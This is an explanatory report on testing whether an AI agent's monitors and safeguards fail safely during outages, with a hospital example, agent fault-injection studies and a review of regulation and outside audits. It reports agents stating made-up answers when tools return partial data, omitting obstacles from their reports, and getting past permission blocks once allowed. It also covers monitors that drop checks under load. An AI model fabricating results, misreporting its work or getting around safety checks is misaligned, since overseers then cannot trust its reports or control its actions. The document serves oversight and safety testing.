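Disaster drills also test people. Facebook credited its drills for losing a data centre with helping it recover smoothly from its October 2021 outage, although none of them had simulated the failure that caused the outage. This is one company's account of its own drills, but it suggests that practice helps people recover even from failures they haven't rehearsed. A drill still won't expose a false assumption that its scenario doesn't test.

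### Slow, stale and intermittent services

A complete loss is the easiest fault to create. It's often the easiest to handle as well, because every program that needs the service gets an error. Partial faults are more awkward. Here are four that the hospital group could inject:

| Fault | How to create it | What could go wrong | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Make each score take nine seconds, one change at a time | The model scores fewer than seven changes a minute while ten arrive | Changes wait, with the most urgent first |
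| Stale data | Keep showing the log's last good page | The counts of changes and scores still match | Pause when the newest entry is 30 seconds old |
| Intermittent loss | Turn the identity service off for 20 seconds in every 40 | No gap reaches the 30-second limit | Pause after 60 seconds of failure in any ten minutes |
| Corrupt output | Give every change a risk score of zero | The system holds nothing and the reviewer has a quiet night | Pause when a planted harmful change gets a low score |

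Under the group's rule, the agent could work all night through the intermittent fault, with the identity service down half the time, because the 30-second timer would restart whenever the service came back. The group also needs a limit on total failure time.

The fourth response relies on the group sending the scoring model a dangerous-looking dummy change every few minutes. The servers must refuse the dummy change whatever score it gets.

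Testers also have to check that the fault happened. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) set up 2,100 runs in which an AI agent's tools were supposed to fail. In 118 of them, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. A fault meant to return incomplete data was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of those. Counting these runs as passes would have overstated how well the agents coped.

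The test equipment can affect the results too. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran every task three ways: without their fault injector, with the injector connected but idle, and with faults injected. The hospital group should do the same, because a test program that slows every login could itself cause the pause the group is trying to measure.

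A test should continue after the service returns. Testers can close one account during the outage and restore the service while the queue is full and every waiting program is trying to reconnect at once. They can then check whether the agent loads the current permissions and restarts slowly. They can also remove the service again a minute later, because a second failure may occur after the agent has left its paused mode but before it has finished its checks.

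### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what the hospital group needs:

- Unmonitored actions are changes that take effect without a required score or human decision. The testers should count them on the servers that receive the changes, because a failed monitor can't count what it missed.
- Time to a safe state runs from the moment the testers break the service until the servers accept no more changes and no step is half finished.
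- Lost alerts are those that should have reached a person but didn't. Testers have to plant the events themselves so that they know how many alerts to expect.
- Staff response runs from the fault to the first correct action. It helps to record separately when someone noticed, when they understood the problem and when they acted.
- False stops are pauses that happen while every service is within its limits.

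False stops give staff a reason to switch a safeguard off. If the agent paused after a single missed signal, it would do well on the other measures but might stop dozens of times a week for trivial network delays. The tests should therefore include harmless faults, such as a five-second gap in the log, during which the agent should keep working.

A tester can use the same timing method to check a developer's published figure, such as OpenAI's 35-second limit for halting a model. The tester starts a harmless job, orders a halt and measures the time from the order to the last output.

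### A safety monitor under heavy load

A monitor that works perfectly in a quiet test can fail when many people use it. The SGLang team, which makes software for running language models, and the AI company Reflection AI published a relevant test on 30 November 2026 as part of a project called Iris. According to *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026), from the testing podcast AI in Testing Daily, the system dropped 18.38% of safety checks with 64 concurrent users and the server's standard memory cleanup. With protected memory, it missed no checks while producing 59.95 million tokens over six hours.

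The podcast's summary does not define "dropped". A dropped check may never have run, may have finished too late, or may have run and lost its result. The summary also does not specify whether users received unchecked replies, which would mean the system failed open. Anyone citing the 18.38% in a safety case should first get answers on both points from SGLang or Reflection AI. The memory setting probably determined whether the server kept data that the checks still needed, but the summary does not explain the mechanism.

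Even so, the result is a useful warning, because few people would think of memory cleanup as a safety setting, and a routine software update could change it. If the hospital group's scoring model dropped checks at that rate, about 110 of the agent's 600 changes an hour would go unscored. The group can't easily reproduce the load, because its own agent sends only ten changes a minute and most of the vendor's traffic probably comes from other customers. It would have to ask the vendor for test results from the vendor's busiest hour.

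An acceptable average speed can also hide checks that are too slow. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a load test of a program that checks AI agents' interactions, running on a single AI processor, with a target of 100 milliseconds per check. At least 90% of checks met the target at every load tested, but at 30 checks a second the slowest 1%, or about 18 checks a minute, began to miss it. If a system let an action through whenever its check took longer than 100 milliseconds, those 18 actions would go unchecked.

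### Losing two services at once

The group's rule covers six services. With four kinds of fault for each, there are 24 single-fault tests. Testing faults in two services at once adds 240 tests, because there are 15 pairs of services and 16 combinations of faults for each pair. At an hour each, those 240 tests would keep one copy of the system busy for ten days. Testing faults in three services at once would take another 53 days.

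Nobody will test everything, so the group should start with pairs of services that share a supplier, a building or a likely cause of failure. For example, a network fault could take out both scoring and paging, and a public holiday could leave the rota short on the night of a planned server move. When any two services are lost completely, the rule requires an immediate pause with no slow running, so a program can mark those tests.

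Testers will leave some combinations of conditions untried. Microsoft's Exchange outage in November 2026 required four conditions at once, so a tester who had tried every pair could still have missed it.

### What AI agents do when their tools fail

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025), a doctoral research plan, described chaos engineering on teams of AI agents as largely unexplored. By the end of 2026, researchers had tested individual agents in thousands of runs, mostly by breaking the agents' tools, such as files, databases and web services.

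Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks and injected nine kinds of fault, using real files and databases. The agents gave the correct answer in 45.6% of the 2,100 runs. They admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%.

The kind of fault explained more of the variation in made-up answers than the choice of model did. When the operating system refused permission to read a file, 78% of runs ended in honest failure. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error, 38% ended in a made-up answer. In one example, an agent that received half the rows reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agents seldom checked the data, repeating the faulty call at most once in 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data.

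Kaynar and colleagues then added a stronger model to watch each agent and check its final answer. This cut made-up answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when data was partial. The stronger model engaged only after an error appeared, and partial data produced no error, so it did not act in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. An instruction not to invent values helped when errors were visible but not when data was partial. A monitor for the hospital agent would have the same weakness if it also engaged only after an error.

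Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from open-source projects. They ran 1,350 tests with two sizes of one model and three agent frameworks. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the completion rate fell only from 96.9% to 91.1% for the larger model and from 99.1% to 95.6% for the smaller one. Monitoring that counted only completed tasks would have shown a small decline.

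The larger model had six times as many parameters but kept no larger share of its fault-free score under faults, although the data can't rule out a modest advantage. Some agents skipped their tools. One did unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Working from memory may be harmless for unit conversions, but a hospital agent that relies on its memory of last week's permission list could give access to someone who has since left.

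Only nine of the 1,905 faults in this experiment were brief or intermittent, because most problems people report on open-source projects are permanent. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about the faults that the group's 30-second timer would miss.

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found a similar difference between loud and quiet faults. Their five agent configurations passed between 77 and 105 of 120 scenarios. On the 40 scenarios with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, the best passed 29 and the weakest 13. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's results on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten, but its results on stale data stayed at three or four in ten with every repair they tried. They wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and treat the finding as a hypothesis. Their method is still useful because AgentCheck replays the identical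 fault after a repair, so a better result can't come from an easier test.

Other designs offer practical lessons:

- *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets a chance of failure for each step, not each task. At 10% a step, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of meeting at least one fault, so longer jobs get a harder test.
- *ReliabilityBench* combines tool faults with changes in how people word a task. Kaynar and colleagues report that, under this combined stress, an agent designed to reflect on its own work held up less well than a simpler one.
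- *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) puts the fault in the model itself, by flipping two bits in one of its weights. The 6,814 runs include eight to 13 fault-free runs of each task, which help to separate the fault's effect from an agent's ordinary variation.
- *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome although the agent had different information. If the hospital agent uses an old permission list, testers should record whether it ever saw the new one. An agent that ignored the new list needs a different repair from one that never received it.

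Giving an agent more freedom to recover can also weaken a safeguard. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted that restriction, the DeepSeek-V4 agent's success on tasks with a permission fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. In a system that fails closed, however, a denied permission may be deliberate. The hospital agent's job includes changing login settings, so the testers should record any attempt to get around a block, successful or not.

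Many of the agents in these experiments were much weaker than the best models of December 2026, so their failure rates may not carry over. But newer models can also leave problems out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The hospital group should not treat "all maintenance completed" in the agent's nightly report as evidence that every service was working.

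A larger gap in this evidence is that it doesn't cover broken monitors. An agent may notice a broken tool because it disrupts the agent's work. A broken monitor may not affect that work at all, in which case even a perfectly honest agent would have nothing to report. The hospital group therefore has to test monitor failures itself.

### One test of the hospital agent

The group tests the assumption that when the identity service fails, the agent stops within 30 seconds and the reviewer can confirm this without using that service. The group builds a copy of the system with the same server software and settings, a separate paging account and an invented patient database. In this copy, the agent makes its usual 600 changes an hour. The testers cut off the identity service, restore it after 20 minutes and keep measuring until the agent is working normally again.

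They do this 20 times: ten during ordinary work, five while the agent is moving a database, and five with a job scheduled to start during the outage. They also do a separate run with a five-second loss to check for false stops.

| Measure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored actions | No change takes effect without a score | One or more do |
| Time to a safe state | No new change starts after 30 seconds, and no step is half finished after five minutes | The agent misses either limit |
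| Scheduled jobs | None runs during the pause | Any job runs |
| Lost alerts | The reviewer gets a page within one minute | The page arrives later or never |
| Staff response | Within ten minutes, the reviewer confirms the stop from the servers' own records | The reviewer can't get in, or relies on the agent's report |
| False stops | A five-second loss causes no pause | The agent pauses |
| Recovery | The agent waits until the service has worked for 30 minutes, then rejects an account closed during the outage | It restarts early or accepts the account |

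A failure in any row means the whole test fails. The group wrote down every limit beforehand, so nobody can decide afterwards that 50 seconds was close enough.

Suppose the agent passes all the ordinary runs and fails all five runs with the database. After 30 seconds the servers reject its changes, as designed, including those it needs to finish or reverse the move, so the database stays split between two machines. The group's rule requires both the rejection and an orderly finish, and nobody had noticed that the two conflict.

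One repair is to let the servers accept, for at most five minutes, changes that complete or reverse a step already under way. The group then has to rerun all the tests, not just the five that failed, because the exception gives the agent a new way to keep working. A faulty agent might label every change as part of an unfinished step.

Even 20 clean runs would be limited evidence. If each run has a chance p of failing, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a system that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 20. The group would need about 300 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A program could carry out these runs in the copy, most of them without the reviewer, but the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

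The copy will also differ from the live system. It probably has fewer users, newer certificates and a reviewer who expects something to happen. Tests on an ordinary Windows configuration, for example, would not have found the defect behind Microsoft's Exchange outage. The group should list the known differences and enter the important ones in its assumption register.

### A limited drill on the live system

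Once the copy passes, the group can run a small part of the test on the real system. For a drill on a Tuesday morning, the group could restrict the agent to 20 office servers with no clinical role, and block only the agent and those servers from reaching the identity service. Cutting the service for everyone would lock clinicians out of patient records.

The block should end automatically after 15 minutes, because the person responsible for removing it might be unable to log in. The testers also need to end it early if the agent changes anything outside the 20 servers, if a clinical system raises an alarm, or if a ward or the reviewer asks them to. The command for ending it early must work without the identity service, and the testers should try it before the drill.

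The drill still carries some risk, since routine commands set off both Facebook's 2021 outage and Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025. The group should postpone it if another service is already impaired. A drill on 20 servers also can't show how the whole hospital network would behave.

Announced drills make staff performance look better than it is, because staff will be at their desks with the procedure open. To get a fairer figure, the group could send the reviewer 20 planted risky changes a month at random times, including nights and weekends. Staff should know that this happens, but not when. Somebody might dismiss a real alert as a drill, so reviewers should treat every alert as real until they have rejected the change.

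### Taking over by hand

A pause is safe only if people can do the urgent work themselves. The group estimated that its hospitals could cope without the agent for nine hours instead of one if someone in IT could open accounts by hand. It can check this with a drill in which it turns the agent off for a shift and gives staff the paper procedure and the list of maintenance due in the next 24 hours.

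Suppose the list has 24 urgent items. At five minutes each, one person could finish in two hours. If that person last renewed a certificate two years ago and now needs 40 minutes per item, the list takes 16 hours. Research on pilots and on clinicians who use decision aids has linked long reliance on automation to weaker manual skills, and some people performed worse after losing the automation than they had before they had it. The hospital group can't tell from these findings how fast its own IT staff will forget, so it needs to time them doing the work.

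A reasonable test would be to draw three people at random from the night rota and pass the group if each of them can open a test account and renew a test certificate within 30 minutes. The group shouldn't ask for volunteers, because they will probably be the people who remember how. It should also track how many of its staff have done each task by hand in the past six months.

Staff should do the drill without AI assistants. Many would otherwise ask a chatbot for the steps, but several chatbots can fail on the same day, as they did in September, and a network fault in the hospital could cut off all of them.

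The drill should also cover handing the work back to the agent. For the first hour, the agent could propose changes and staff could make them, comparing its list with their own. If the agent proposes closing an account that staff opened by hand that morning, it may be working from old data.

If staff can't meet the 30-minute target, the group can train them and repeat the drill. Until they pass, it should change the coping time back to one hour.

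## Legal requirements and outside review

The hospital group chose to test its safeguards, and few laws would have required it to. Of the rules in force at the end of 2026, DORA most clearly requires firms to map their dependencies and rehearse losing them, but it is an EU regulation for banks and other financial firms and isn't specific to AI. The laws written for AI developers mostly let them decide whether a failed monitor or an unstaffed night shift matters.

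### Laws for AI systems and their developers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in the system or its surroundings. The measures "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but providers can choose others. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to stop it "in a safe state". On a natural reading, a stop button that leaves a patient database split between two servers would not meet this requirement.

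The Act covers staffing in less detail. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not specify hours or staff numbers. Article 25 requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. The provider's technical documentation must also cover how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, which would reveal some infrastructure assumptions to a regulator who asked for it. None of these articles specifically requires a test with the monitor switched off.

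These duties were set to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so anyone relying on them should check which date now applies. Many systems fall outside these duties. The hospital group's agent probably isn't high-risk, because it is neither a medical device nor a safety component of the infrastructure the Act lists.

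Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which took effect on 2 August 2025 and have been enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A signatory whose model poses systemic risks sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. OpenAI's promise to record such conditions closely follows the Code's wording.

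If a developer's explanation relies on a monitor, an honest report would have to include the loss of that monitor. The Code therefore comes closer than the Act to requiring developers to disclose infrastructure assumptions, though someone has to identify an assumption first, and the public may never see the disclosure. The Code also requires signatories to give the people who manage these risks enough staff and computing resources. Its provisions on the strength of safeguards focus on attacks such as jailbreaks and do not specifically require outage tests.

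California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must cover the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company, but the law sets no requirements for backup, staffing levels or vendor failure. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These include a death caused by loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but a day-long monitor crash alone would not count.

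The most useful legal requirement may be that developers follow their own frameworks. OpenAI uses a single document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In it, OpenAI promises round-the-clock incident response, so leaving a weekend unstaffed could arguably break Californian law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Unfortunately, developers can avoid this risk by promising less in their frameworks.

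### What a bank would have to do

DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied since 17 January 2025. Suppose a bank had the hospital group's arrangement, with an agent that changes its payment systems and a vendor's model that scores each change. The bank would have to:

- map the links between its systems and document which processes depend on outside technology suppliers
- keep a register of all its technology service contracts, including the subcontractors behind critical functions, for its supervisor
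- test its continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch from main systems to backups
- assess whether it relies too heavily on one supplier, and plan how it would leave a supplier of critical functions

For critical functions, the bank's contracts must also let the bank inspect and audit the vendor, and require the vendor to test its contingency plans. DORA can therefore affect an AI developer that isn't a financial firm.

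DORA would probably require the bank to disclose the shared identity service to its supervisor and test what happens without it, provided the bank had classified the agent's work as supporting a critical or important function. But DORA is mainly about keeping services running, so a bank whose agent fails open could pass a continuity test because payments continued while the monitor was down. The test also has to count the changes that went unscored during the outage.

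NIS2, a broader directive, covers EU hospitals and requires backup management, disaster recovery and supply-chain security in less detail. The US government has not designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 policy report, argues that the sector therefore lacks asset mapping and protection standards. ARI worries mostly about attacks, but without a map it is also harder to find out which AI vendors depend on the same data centre.

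### Voluntary guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems. It also recommends working mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. An organisation that followed this advice would test its halt command, but perhaps only while its other systems were working.

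UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, first appeared in April 2020. Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco blackout, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case, an independent assessment, attention to degraded operation, and indicators of whether the safety case's claims remain true in use. A company claiming to conform would have to support a statement such as "a remote agent answers promptly" and keep measuring whether it holds.

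Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived. Older safety engineering may be more helpful. One of their sample goals for the planning stage is that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". If the hospital group had adopted that goal at the start, it would have had to ask what else stops working if the identity service fails.

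| Rule or guidance | Status | Would a developer have to disclose an infrastructure assumption? | Would anyone have to test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Law; date for high-risk systems subject to the proposed delay | Partly, to regulators | Not specifically |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to meeting duties that began in August 2025 | Probably, to the AI Office, if the risk argument relies on it | Not specifically |
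| SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Only if the developer puts it in its framework | No |
| DORA | Law since January 2025 | Yes, if a bank's contract requires it | Yes, for a bank's critical functions |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | No | Recommended in general terms |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Yes, to an independent assessor | Yes, to support the claims |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

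Under deadlines set in December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if no audit has been done.

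The published commitments don't mention how available monitoring must be or how it will be staffed. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could reasonably argue that a control has to be running to do either, but the contract with each company will determine whether the auditor may ask for uptime records and staff rotas.

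The January standards are a better opportunity because the companies are still writing them. The standards could cover much of the problem with one sentence requiring that a model's access to outside systems stop within a stated time if monitoring stops, and that the company test this every quarter.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI had already set out a fairly demanding role for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September document that requires a safety case to state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk. Assessors are to ask whether the team followed the case's conditions, and to test safeguards under realistic operating conditions. If a case required a reviewer on duty at all times, assessors would clearly have to check the rota.

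The first pilots are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Neither OpenAI nor these organisations have described a scope that includes monitoring uptime or staffing, though three of the four scopes give an assessor some reason to ask about them.

METR's work comes closest to an outside review of infrastructure assumptions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it has preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitors. METR's summer assessment examined how much agent activity the monitors covered, and a new one could also measure their downtime.

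Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. One claim the team will assess is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. This claim assumes that monitoring and logging worked throughout that use. If the monitor was down for a day, or the log lost an hour, the lack of recorded attempts during that time is not evidence that none occurred. Apollo therefore needs the outage records, even though its scope doesn't mention them.

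Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment evaluations, starting in early December. The embedded staff can read safety case documents, so they could at least check whether those documents list the services that must be running. They can request more access and will publish what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, which has little to do with outages.

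Critics complain that outside assessors have less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessing organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

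These limits matter more for infrastructure than for most subjects. An assessor can study a model's behaviour from transcripts, but evidence of a broken monitor or a swapped night shift is usually in engineers' chat messages. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a night engineer mentions that paging failed in October and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo will need the log to prove it, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

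### What a reviewer should request

Six kinds of evidence would let an outside reviewer check a safety case's infrastructure assumptions. The hospital group should be able to produce all of them within a few days.

| Evidence | What to check | A reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency map | Trace one safeguard down to its power, login service and vendors | The map stops at the vendor's name |
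| Assumption register | Each entry has evidence, an owner and a warning sign | Every entry has good evidence, which suggests that nobody looked hard |
| Outage logs | Times for every safeguard over the past year, including planned maintenance | The log covers the AI system but not its monitor |
| Staffing rosters | Who actually worked, including nights and public holidays | Only the planned rota exists |
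| Test results | Limits written before the test, and results of failed runs | All tests took place with other services working |
| Vendor contracts | Subcontractors, notice of changes, audit rights and the definition of downtime | The vendor can change its host without telling anyone |

The documents are most useful together. Suppose the outage log shows that the scoring model was down from 2:00 to 2:40 one night in March. The reviewer can look up who was on duty, when that person was paged and how many changes the servers accepted. At its usual ten changes a minute, an agent that failed open would have made 400 during the outage. Under the group's new rule, changes should stop at 2:00 and, if the duty manager allowed slow running after half an hour, resume at no more than two a minute.

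The reviewer should choose the nights, because the group would naturally offer its best ones. If nobody was on duty on 5% of nights, a random sample of 20 nights has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance. Adding nights that looked risky in advance, such as New Year's Eve, would also be sensible.

The findings also need an expiry rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit conclusions state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. It also proposes four levels of assurance, with less reliance on the company's own statements at each higher level. For example, an outside reviewer could page the night reviewer at 3 am without warning to check directly whether they respond, rather than rely on the company's rota.

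### Do safety cases just produce paperwork?

A reviewer with all six kinds of evidence can still reach the wrong answer by looking for reasons to agree. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson warns that confirmation bias will lead people who set out to argue that a system is safe to notice the evidence that supports them and discount the rest. She argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as a hazard analysis does. She also argues that there is little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

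Fourteen people died in September 2006 when a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft about two years earlier. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE had left roughly 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without properly reading the reports.

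Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who run AI monitors can easily reason the same way. After a monitor has run for a year without trouble, it seems reliable, and they treat the assessment of what would happen without it as a formality.

The strongest reply to Leveson is in the review itself, where Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended keeping the method but making the documents shorter and easier to understand, having the operator's own staff write them, and renaming them "risk cases". Later methods try to build in opposition through counter-cases and recorded defeaters, and OpenAI's training guidelines require a dissenting report. Defenders can also point out that a company without a safety case still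 decides whether to deploy its system, but its reasoning is harder to inspect.

Leveson's complaint about evidence still stands, since nobody has shown that counter-cases or dissenting reports prevent accidents. Her preferred methods also lack strong comparative evidence. But they work well with safety cases, as Mylius shows by using STPA results in one. Before reading a safety case, a reviewer can apply Leveson's point by listing all the ways the safeguards could be unavailable. Reading the case first will probably make the list shorter. If the case omits half the list, the omissions need explaining.

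### Who gets to see the evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting sensitive information by publishing summaries or redacted reports and giving the full version to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions and give reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

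The embedded assessments already work partly this way. OpenAI can request redactions from Transluce's public report, while a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have the least information about these models, so the committee's ability to understand a technical report matters a great deal.

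What an outside review reveals depends largely on who decides what to withhold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits that METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. METR wants clearer standards for what future assessors and the public should see.

For infrastructure, the line between public and confidential information seems fairly easy to draw. The public version can include uptime, test dates and whether the auditor saw the full dependency map. Server locations, names on the rota and the details of an unrepaired weakness belong in the confidential version. A finding that a system fails open could stay confidential for a fixed period, such as 90 days, while the developer repairs it. In its September document, OpenAI already asks for time to fix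 problems before publication, but an open-ended delay would remove much of the pressure to fix them.

Giving the public a summary and auditors the details leaves out customers. The hospital group's safety case depends on whether its vendor's model is running, but the group won't learn from a public summary that the model shares a cloud host with the paging service. DORA requires contract terms that let a bank demand this kind of information, but a hospital has to negotiate for it, preferably together with other hospitals that use the same vendor.
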